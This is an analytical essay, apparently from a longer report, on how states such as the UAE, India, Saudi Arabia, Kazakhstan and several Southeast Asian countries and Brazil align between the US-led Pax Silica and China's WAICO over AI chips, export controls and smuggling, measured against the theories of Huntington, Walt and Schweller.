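While Beijing works to replace American chips, Chinese AI companies use as many of them as they can get. Much of this use was legal until November. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew American officials' attention to how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) discusses Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

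The rest is smuggling, which leaves traces in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues believe that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions, and put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The customs category they use includes ordinary servers, but the average price was $350,000 to $450,000, so they infer that many of the machines contained AI chips. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

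Huntington and Walt are of little help in explaining China's chip policy, because both write about what states do, and here the state and its companies want different things. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing faces a dilemma because it wants to support domestic chipmakers while keeping its AI companies competitive abroad. Limiting orders of H200s serves the first aim, and tolerating rented chips in Malaysia serves the second.

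A state can borrow from its rival while still balancing against it. In the 1930s the Soviet Union hired American engineers to design its tractor factories without joining the West. Buying chips is arguably compatible with balancing in the same way, because the chips stay in China and keep working. Renting them is harder to reconcile with balancing, since the owner can end the contract and the November rule gives Washington a way to make the owner do so.

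The sellers' behaviour is harder to explain than the buyers'. A realist would expect a leading power to deny its main challenger the means to catch up, yet American and Southeast Asian firms supplied Chinese buyers, and part of the US government approved. Huntington foresaw this in 1993, when he wrote that commercial motives would undermine Western attempts to hold others down. But he was writing about missiles and reactors, which a buyer keeps. A firm that rents out compute also gives Washington something to cut off. The share of their compute that Chinese firms still rent or smuggle may therefore be a better measure of China's progress in balancing than Huawei's sales.

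## Why the United Arab Emirates and India joined the American side

Few countries can afford to build their own chip industry, as China is doing. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India both want to be AI powers, and both joined Pax Silica in early 2026. Walt's theory roughly predicts this, while Huntington's ranking of cultures suggests the opposite. But their joining supports Walt's theory only if the UAE joined because it feared Iran and India because it feared China. India's reasons come close to that, but the UAE's look more like the ones Schweller describes, where states join the stronger side for what they can gain.

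### What the two governments signed

Neither the UAE nor India took part in the first signing in December 2025, which Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes. The UAE signed the coalition's founding declaration the following month, and India signed it on 20 February. In the copy published by the Lithuanian government, the closest thing to a promise of chips is a commitment that members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. A member government could refuse a partner a licence without breaking that commitment.

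On 15 November 2026 both countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, along with the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. According to the State Department's account, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports at length, the signatories agreed to:

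- use a common framework to identify sensitive technologies (including software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity) and critical infrastructure (including ports, energy networks and digital platforms);
- work together to protect both, and enforce their own national policies more strongly against "undue access, influence or control";
- reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and address economic coercion and practices that distort markets.

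They also proposed five working groups to turn this into practical cooperation. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that it leaves open how governments will carry it out. No signatory has committed to any specific action if another is coerced, although the declaration's line that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all" sounds like an alliance.

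The text does not name China, but Beijing seems to have understood it as aimed at China. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded the next day that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed circles, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026). The Indian and Emirati press presented the signing differently. An Indian news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), placed it in the context of competition with China. In Abu Dhabi, Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) presented it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. Headlines are weak evidence of motive, but these two are consistent with the rest of the record.

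The UAE may eventually have to give up a lot to comply with the clause on infrastructure. A subsidiary of COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping company, runs a container terminal at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, and terminals are among the assets that the signatories agreed to protect. If the UAE restricted that concession, it would show that its signature was a serious commitment. India has less to give up because it already keeps Chinese suppliers out of its 5G networks.

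### How G42 changed suppliers

The UAE conducts much of its AI policy through one company, G42. Its chairman, Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of the president, so the interests of company and state are much less likely to conflict than in China. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes how G42 used to equip its data centres with Huawei hardware. Its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

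American officials distrusted G42. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence had assessed in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, which China then used to improve two types of air-to-air missile. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. The Biden administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, a blacklist that would have cut it off from American technology.

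In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. During 2024 G42 removed that equipment and sold Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the American and Emirati governments backed the deal with security assurances. ServerNews's *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that G42 is believed to have agreed with the American administration to give up all dealings with China in return for advanced chips.

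The UAE had refused a similar bargain a few years earlier. In 2020 Washington agreed to sell it F-35 fighters, but American officials wanted Huawei out of Emirati telecoms networks first, among other conditions. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks and kept Huawei. It later dropped Huawei, but only in data centres, when the reward was AI chips. Emirati culture and the country's neighbours had not changed in those two years, but the offer had, and ChatGPT's release in between had made the chips look far more valuable.

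### The chips and the conditions

G42 made concessions early but waited a long time for American chips. When Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a technology framework and a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first part as a 1-gigawatt data centre, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

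The UAE accepted heavy conditions. American companies would run the data centres and sell the cloud services. The UAE agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. It also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy, more than twice its annual output.

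Permission and delivery are easy to confuse, and most of the large numbers in circulation refer to permission.

| Date | Event | Number of chips |
|---|---|---:|
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement for the whole country | Up to 500,000 a year |
| November 2025 | US approval of sales to G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| July 2026 | US exemption from individual licences | No public limit |
| August 2026 | Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, reports a deployment | 16,000 |
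| December 2026 | G42 completes the first two campus buildings | Room for roughly 100,000 |

ServerNews reports that in January 2026, two months after the first approval, G42 still expected its first advanced chips "within months". CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) gives the clearest published figure for chips in use, which is Aleria's 16,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft also had chips in the UAE, which it put at the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in late 2025.

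*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings on the campus were complete on 8 December 2026, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. Nobody has published the number of chips inside. Mattone puts the finished 5-gigawatt campus at 2.5 million processors, or one for every 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts could supply about 100,000. This is a maximum, since a finished building may be half empty. Even if both buildings are full, the UAE has received in nineteen months about a fifth of what the preliminary agreement allowed in one year.

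Washington made its largest concession on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy the most advanced American chips without a licence for each shipment. The exemption also covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies in the country, among them Microsoft and OpenAI. Other Emirati buyers apparently still need the licence that Washington has required since 2023. The regulation's stated reason is to reward the UAE for its part in the American war against Iran, not for its membership of Pax Silica, which was then six months old.

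As a condition, G42 must become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone, which means by about April 2027. ServerNews, relaying the Wall Street Journal, however, describes the nine months as the minimum period for which G42 can buy freely. Huntington's torn countries had to change their civilisation before the West would take them in, but nobody has asked the UAE to change anything so fundamental.

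Critics in Washington worried that China would end up renting the compute, and the November rule on remote access partly addresses this. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision "corrupt". Four days before Trump took office, entities linked to Tahnoon had bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The company has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips. If Warren is right, the UAE got its chips partly by enriching the president's family, which theories about how states respond to power or culture would do little to explain.

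### Fear of Iran and hope of gain

The war makes the UAE's alignment with the United States look like balancing against Iran. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran threatened to destroy the OpenAI facility on the new campus, according to reports listed by ServerNews. These attacks and threats give the UAE a strong reason to want American protection.

Fear of Iran is unlikely to have been the original motive, however. The technology company G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers and replaced its Huawei servers in 2023 and 2024, when relations between the UAE and Iran were improving. The UAE had sent its ambassador back to Tehran in 2022. Iran also threatened the data centres after the UAE had agreed to host them, so the alignment helped to cause that threat. Fear of Iran may still explain why the UAE fought alongside Washington in 2026 and why Washington then relaxed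 its terms.

Fear of the United States is a more plausible explanation. G42 faced both a threat and an offer, which are hard to separate because a threat to withhold chips from anyone who uses Huawei is also an offer of chips to anyone who stops. The Entity List was a different kind of threat, since it would have taken away technology that G42 already had.

But the UAE has done far more than remove Chinese equipment, which would have been enough to keep it off a blacklist. It also promised $1.4 trillion and built one of the largest AI campuses in the world. Peng Xiao now presents AI services as a possible export business for the country, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The UAE expects to sell oil for fewer years than it would like, so it has an obvious use for such a business. Its behavior fits band-wagoning for profit about as well as any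 state's could.

Schweller's explanation also implies that the UAE would change sides for a better offer, but this remains untested. Huawei tried to sell the UAE its AI chips, ServerNews reports, but Huawei cannot meet demand at home and its best chips are well behind Nvidia's. The UAE's decision to turn them down is therefore not evidence of loyalty to the American side.

### Saudi Arabia gets chips without joining

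Saudi Arabia resembles the UAE in most of the ways that Huntington or Walt would consider important. It is a rich Arab monarchy that relies on American arms and has long feared Iran. Yet in August 2026 it belonged to neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, and it was not among the ten governments that signed in San Francisco in November.

Saudi Arabia has done well anyway. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain, the AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the same number as for G42. By September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That is more than the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, though Humain has not yet built most of it.

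A Gulf state could therefore get American chips without joining the coalition. The UAE has the July exemption, which Saudi Arabia apparently lacks, but it earned that exemption in a war. The UAE seems to have joined more as a courtesy after making its bargain than as a condition of getting the chips.

Saudi Arabia also seems to be hedging more than the UAE in AI itself. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023 and Alibaba has a cloud joint venture in the country, while Humain builds on American chips, so China and the United States both supply the sector. It is harder to tell whether the Saudi government maintains the Chinese services so that it can switch in a crisis, or whether they remain simply because Saudi companies find them cheap. Neither culture nor threat explains the difference between the two monarchies very well. It may be due to the history of the Emirati company G42,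 which had more to prove because Washington had once considered blacklisting it.

### India's accession

India had much less to gain in chips than the UAE did from joining Pax Silica. It has never needed a licence for most of the chips that the UAE waited years to buy, and it was already in the more favourable export category to which the Commerce Department moved the UAE in July 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put India under a quota, but Washington had dropped that rule nine months before India joined.

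Indian expectations of the coalition were somewhat confused. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Indian press played up the coalition's importance for semiconductors, although the State Department had always described it as mainly about AI. Others saw a "club" whose members could pressure outsiders at chokepoints in the chip supply chain. This second view suggests a defensive reason to join, since a country that has once been subject to quotas might reasonably want to be a member when the next ones are set, even if membership guarantees nothing.

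Trade strongly influenced when India joined. When Pax Silica began, the United States was charging tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. In early February 2026, Trump announced a deal that cut the rate to 18 per cent, and the two governments said they would trade more in data-centre goods, including AI chips. India's foreign minister attended an American meeting on critical minerals that month. On 20 February, India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the sidelines of the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. According to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026), that was the first global AI summit held in the Global South.

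The phrase in that headline is Helberg's, and he was presumably thinking of Chinese minerals. The June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's best models applied to Indians too, but India and the UAE both signed the San Francisco Declaration five months later. The order did not frighten either government into leaving the coalition, but that is a low bar because staying in requires almost nothing of them.

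### Compute, models and a position on governance

India's AI programme is modest. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission's main product is a pool of about 38,000 processors that researchers and start-ups can rent at a subsidised price, and the government announced plans at the summit to add 20,000 more. G42's first two buildings might hold 100,000 processors for the United Arab Emirates, which has less than a hundredth of India's population.

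The Mission also pays for Indian models. At the summit, Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained in India and designed to work well in Indian languages. This makes them useful in a country where hundreds of millions of people do not read English. But they are far behind the frontier, and Sarvam trained them on Nvidia chips.

American companies are spending far more on AI in India than the Indian government is. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of investment in India, together 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. In its February 2026 budget the government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It is therefore unlikely to be trying to replace American technology.

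India's position on AI governance overlaps with Washington's but is not the same. India had reached a pro-innovation approach by itself before it joined Pax Silica. Guidelines that its government published in November 2025, three months before joining, include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and propose no general AI law. News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports that Helberg said at the signing ceremony that both countries were affirming a pro-innovation approach, and that he spoke of open, democratic innovation.

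India and the United States differ over who should benefit from AI and who should decide how it is governed. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued at the summit that AI should be widely shared, especially with poorer countries, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration along those lines. But Kratsios, from the White House, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. India had endorsed something close to the opposite in July 2025, when BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

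India still belongs to BRICS and holds its chair in 2026. Membership does not necessarily mean distance from Washington, since the UAE has been a member since 2024 and relies on American chips. BRICS also gives both countries a way to deal with China on AI without joining WAICO. Xi Jinping has promised new AI application centres with BRICS and the Arab League, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

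### The border and strategic autonomy

In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas. Twenty Indian soldiers died in the first deadly clash on the border for 45 years. Two weeks later India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and later hundreds more. In 2021 it left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. China also arms Pakistan, whose air force used Chinese fighters and missiles against India in May 2025.

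Excluding Chinese suppliers after a clash is a clear sign of balancing against China. AI is more loosely linked to defence cooperation with Washington. The United States made India a "major defence partner" in 2016, and in 2023 the two governments launched a joint technology programme that covered AI, chips and jet engines. But Pax Silica has no military content.

Joining the American side conflicts with a tradition that Indian officials call strategic autonomy. India avoids formal alliances and expects to deal with every major power on its own terms. It buys Russian oil and air-defence missiles despite American objections. Many Indians would dislike being told that their country is on anyone's side.

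When Trump raised tariffs on India to 50 per cent in August 2025, Modi travelled to China within days, for the first time in seven years, and direct flights between the two countries soon resumed. Walt's theory predicts this kind of shift when a great power starts to look more hostile. But the improvement in relations was limited to visits and flights. India kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and kept TikTok banned, even after the dispute with Washington ended. When the tariffs fell, India moved back towards the United States within three weeks.

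The threat from China seems to determine which suppliers India rejects, while strategic autonomy limits how much it will promise to anyone else. These are compatible because a government can balance without joining an alliance, and a non-binding declaration suits a government that is wary of commitments. The trade deal still complicates the case for Walt's theory, since the tariff cut was both a sign of better intentions and an offer, and Schweller would say that India responded to the offer.

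Huntington deserves some credit too, since his 1996 book forecast that India and the United States would draw closer, though not on cultural grounds.

### Applying the signs

| Response | United Arab Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None. | None towards the West. It shuts out Chinese apps. |
| Band-wagoning (Huntington's sense) | Little. It aligned its security rules with American ones to get chips. | Little. It had elections and English-style courts long before Pax Silica, and wrote its own AI guidelines. |
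| Band-wagoning (realist sense) | Strong. G42 dropped Chinese suppliers and accepted American operators, mainly for gain. | Weak. India wanted lower tariffs but gave up little in AI. |
| Balancing against the United States | None. | Weak. It pays for its own models but runs them on American chips. |
| Balancing against another power with American help | Some, against Iran, since the war of 2026. | Strong, against China, since 2020. |
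| Hedging | Weak within AI. It keeps Chinese suppliers in other fields. | Weak within AI. It keeps Russian arms and a role in BRICS. |

The best argument that the UAE is band-wagoning in Huntington's sense comes from social reforms unrelated to AI. Since 2020 the government has relaxed its laws on alcohol and on unmarried couples living together, introduced civil marriage for non-Muslims and moved the weekend to Saturday and Sunday. Kemal Atatürk also adopted Western customs, including a new weekend, but he wanted to westernize Turkish society, whereas the Emirati reforms mostly serve foreigners, who make up almost nine-tenths of the population. The country still has no political parties. Its rulers are buying Western technology and making Western engineers comfortable, which Huntington's book calls reformism.

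India is harder for Huntington to explain. It is a democracy with a free-market AI policy, and an American official praised it as such. But sharing Western institutions is not enough to make a state band-wagon, since India kept its distance from Washington for four decades after its constitution came into force in 1950. Huntington also counts a state as band-wagoning only if it is trying to join the West, and Indian governments of every party have denied that they want to.

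Both countries may be hedging. For the UAE, the argument is that it cut ties with China only where Washington was watching. Huawei still supplies Emirati mobile networks, COSCO still has its terminal, and the two air forces train together. Even in AI, researchers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think, a reasoning model they released with G42 in 2025, on an open model from China's Alibaba. Four weeks after Washington lifted its ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models, G42 joined a group promoting open AI models, and Peng Xiao called such models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). He may have been thinking of the ban.

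This falls short of the stricter test for hedging, because phone networks and ports are different fields from AI, a downloaded model costs very little, and the founder of the open-model group is itself American. The UAE has kept the ability to repair its relations with China later. It would need years to replace its American data centres, and if G42 becomes an American company, Washington will have a say in that too.

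India hedges differently, because the power it guards against in AI is the United States. It already refuses most Chinese technology, so it can't play Huawei off against Nvidia. Instead it funds its own models and a public stock of chips, and in January 2025 its IT minister said that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, where no data would go to China. Indian ministries could fall back on these models if Washington cut off American ones again. But the fallback runs on American chips, and its funding is a small fraction of what Google and Microsoft are spending. A large increase in the IndiaAI Mission's budget after the June ban would be the best evidence that India takes the risk seriously.

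## How Kazakhstan, Southeast Asia and Brazil keep ties to both sides

The UAE and India turned away Chinese AI suppliers, the UAE to get American chips and India mainly because of its border with China. Kazakhstan has so far turned nobody away. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of WAICO, China's organisation for AI cooperation. In October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to belong to both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

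Other states keep ties to both powers in less formal ways. Indonesia and Brazil belong to WAICO but use American chips, and Malaysia and Thailand host data centres for both American and Chinese companies.

### What each side wants from Kazakhstan

Washington mainly wants minerals from Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any country except Canada. Uranium matters to AI only because data centres need electricity. Gallium is more directly relevant because manufacturers use it in some chips, and China banned its export to the United States in December 2024. The mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year in Kazakhstan, about 2 per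 cent of world output. That would make the country the second-largest producer, because China produces nearly all the rest.

China buys plenty of Kazakhstan's minerals but has less need of them for AI. It seems to want Kazakhstan's public support. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph, spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General, and opened in Mandarin. RUSI observes that governments settle such arrangements in advance. Tokayev's minister had just signed up with the Americans, so the president's presence supported Beijing's claim that WAICO is open to everyone.

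Kazakhstan wants to develop another industry alongside oil, which makes up about half of its exports. The Americans can offer more help with this. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s. Firebird, an American developer, has signed framework agreements for a data-centre site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with large power stations. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, at a planned cost of $10 billion. He wants 186 megawatts running in 2027, about as much as the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus. Construction has started, but the chips still need American licences.

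China's contribution is smaller. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) mentions AlemLLM, a national language model that Kazakhstan launched with the Chinese company 01.AI. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) points out that China is also a neighbor and one of Kazakhstan's main trading partners. Kazakhstan therefore has good reasons to accept a Chinese invitation even if it brings little AI.

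Kazakhstan hedges in models but not in chips, by the stricter definition of hedging as keeping both rivals as suppliers in the same field. Besides AlemLLM, it has two Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, built on weights published by the American company Meta. Different teams made them, so the duplication may owe as much to competition between institutes as to any plan for a crisis. Kazakhstan depends on Washington for hardware. Its first supercomputer was late because it had to wait for an American export licence, and it responded by planning to buy far more American chips.

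Kazakhstan has followed what its diplomats call a multi-vector foreign policy since the 1990s, and it deals with several powers in other industries too. In June 2025 it chose Russia's Rosatom to lead the construction of its first large nuclear power plant and said a Chinese company would build the second. A Chinese firm already mines tungsten there, and an American one agreed in November 2025 to develop another deposit. Joining both AI groups was therefore as much a habit as a response to AI. It doesn't show that Kazakh officials weighed the two systems and found them equally attractive.

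### The letter of August 2026

On 14 August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning its AI partners that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined the Chinese one. The letter was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. Kazakhstan was one of them, according to the press release *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026).

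The draft did not name China, but it said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment, not just a "membership subscription". *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's double membership had alarmed Washington. Seven weeks earlier, the day after Kazakhstan signed, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had called the coalition "very flexible" and a "two-way street" (IANS, *AI security*, 2026).

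*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an American official explaining that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote a competing one. China replied that forcing countries to choose sides would hold back progress everywhere, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

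The official's argument is stronger when applied to chip sales than to WAICO membership. Washington has to trust a partner not to pass on what it sells, and Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia. But WAICO does not oblige its members to share technology, so leaving it would not improve Kazakhstan's ability to stop smuggled servers. The Times of Central Asia sensibly argues that compatibility depends on what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether this affects particular American projects. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, goes further and argues that the two groups recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain" rather than from opposed ideological camps. That fits Kazakhstan, which sells minerals through Pax Silica and discusses rules in WAICO. It would fit less well if WAICO started to set technical standards that favour Chinese equipment.

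Alekeyev reports that Washington had not sent the letter by 9 November and that the wording could still change. When the draft leaked, the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and Astana has not commented publicly. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Radio Free Europe's regional service, reports that maps of a "new Cold War" spread online that month.

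The leak had little visible effect on Kazakhstan, which stayed in both groups. American business also continued, and on 2 October the national telecoms company signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre. Later that autumn, Tokayev and the King of Jordan hosted a meeting in Kazakhstan on AI and security for Central Asian leaders. Writing in a newspaper close to the government, Alekeyev says approvingly that Kazakhstan gives the two powers different roles. It offers Washington support for its norms and a place to promote them, and offers Beijing its presence in an institution. He may overrate this approach, since neither power has much need of a platform in Astana, and Kazakhstan's uranium probably matters more to the Americans.

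No other state is known to have joined both groups since the leak. The warning may have deterred some, but double membership was already rare. In mid-August, Kazakhstan was the only state in both WAICO, which had 38 founding members, and Pax Silica, which had 25 signatories. Another three months without a second case is therefore weak evidence that the warning deterred anyone.

A leaked draft may suit Washington better than a letter it has sent. If it sent the letter and Kazakhstan refused to leave WAICO, American officials would have to expel a large supplier of uranium or let the refusal pass. They could also apply pressure more quietly, by having the Commerce Department delay the licences for Ekibastuz without mentioning WAICO. A long unexplained delay would be the first real sign that Washington is prepared to go further than a draft. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom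 Haidar interviewed, thinks his country is unlikely to abandon cooperation with China on AI, but that much depends on how far Washington is prepared to go.

### The five countries in the November rule

Washington did act against five other countries. Since 19 November, local buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed a licence for advanced American chips, and data centres with large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. It is too early to say whether any of the five governments will change its policy in response, so the best guide for now is how they dealt with earlier American pressure.

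Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, had tried to help Washington without accepting its authority. The city accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, but under 2 per cent of shipments went there, because many customers use Singapore only for invoicing. Ministers said in 2025 that Singapore was not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used the city to deceive suppliers. In February of that year prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about where servers would end up. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore brought the case under its own fraud law, which helped the Americans without committing Singapore to enforcing their export controls.

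This did not keep Singapore off the list. Its inclusion also counts against an argument in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a London School of Economics paper. Tran argues that because outsiders cannot see inside AI systems, they come to rely on trustworthy institutions, such as Singapore's schemes for auditing and certifying AI, and that this gives the city influence over both great powers. Singapore's good reputation for regulation did not persuade the Commerce Department to trust Singaporean chip buyers; auditing a model for fairness does not show where a server went.

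Malaysia gave way more openly, after coming close to hedging in chips, the field where hedging is hardest. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would be the first to deploy Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company. A week earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export controls.

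In early July 2025 the press reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later Malaysia began requiring anyone re-exporting advanced American chips to get a permit and give thirty days' notice. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States, promising under certain conditions to match American restrictions imposed for economic security. China said it had grave concerns about the agreement. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had prompted the agreement, which left Malaysia's promise in doubt.

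Malaysia still became subject to a licence requirement, but it came sixteen months after the first reports of the restrictions. In those months, Chinese and American companies kept building in the southern state of Johor. A Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that cooperation had been pointless, but if the permits delayed the restrictions, they were a small concession for the time gained. Malaysia never turned away Chinese tenants, which would have satisfied Washington most.

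Thailand has been quieter. It is a treaty ally of the United States but also buys Chinese tanks and has ordered a Chinese submarine, so it is used to dealing with both countries. Amazon has promised it $5 billion of data centres and Google $1 billion, while TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, announced plans in 2025 to spend $8.8 billion on hosting data there. The rule may affect TikTok less than that figure suggests, because it exempts systems that recommend posts to users. The exemption would not cover training ByteDance's language models in Thailand.

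The rule was meant to stop deals like one made in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company, Indosat, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a customer in Shanghai to use, apparently without breaking any law. At roughly 36,000 units of total processing performance per chip, the purchase comes to about 83 million units, some seven times the new threshold, so the same arrangement would now need a licence.

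Indonesia's long-standing doctrine of a "free and active" foreign policy means joining no bloc and talking to all of them. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025, and that July it promised the United States that it would lift its restrictions on exports of critical minerals. A year later it became a founding member of WAICO. It can do this partly because the United States and China both want its metals. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of its nickel refining, and it is the largest exporter of refined tin, which manufacturers use to solder chips to circuit boards.

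Brazil's case is close to a test of Walt's theory, because the United States threatened it directly. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs of 50 per cent on Brazilian goods and demanded that Brazil stop prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. This gave Brazil's government strong reason to think worse of American intentions. Brazil had declined to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme eight months before the threat. It joined WAICO a year after the threat, although the United States had lifted many of the tariffs by then.

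Brazil moved in the direction Walt predicts, but this is weaker evidence for his theory than it seems, because Brazil would probably have liked an organisation such as WAICO anyway. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had hosted a BRICS summit that called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and it ended two days before Trump's announcement. Brazil also has not moved its AI industry away from American technology. In September 2025 the government offered tax relief to data centres regardless of who owned them, and one of the projects that followed was for TikTok in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, and an American government agency has approved a large loan to its main rare-earth mine. Brazil has expressed its anger at Washington mostly through diplomacy, where it risks little.

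### How South Korea used delay

South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, belongs to Pax Silica and hosts 28,500 American soldiers. Tran argues that it still hedges, by delaying decisions. He borrows the idea from finance, where an option is the right to decide later. A government that doesn't know which technology or great power will do best may lock itself in to the wrong one by committing early, so it has reason to put off any decision it can't reverse.

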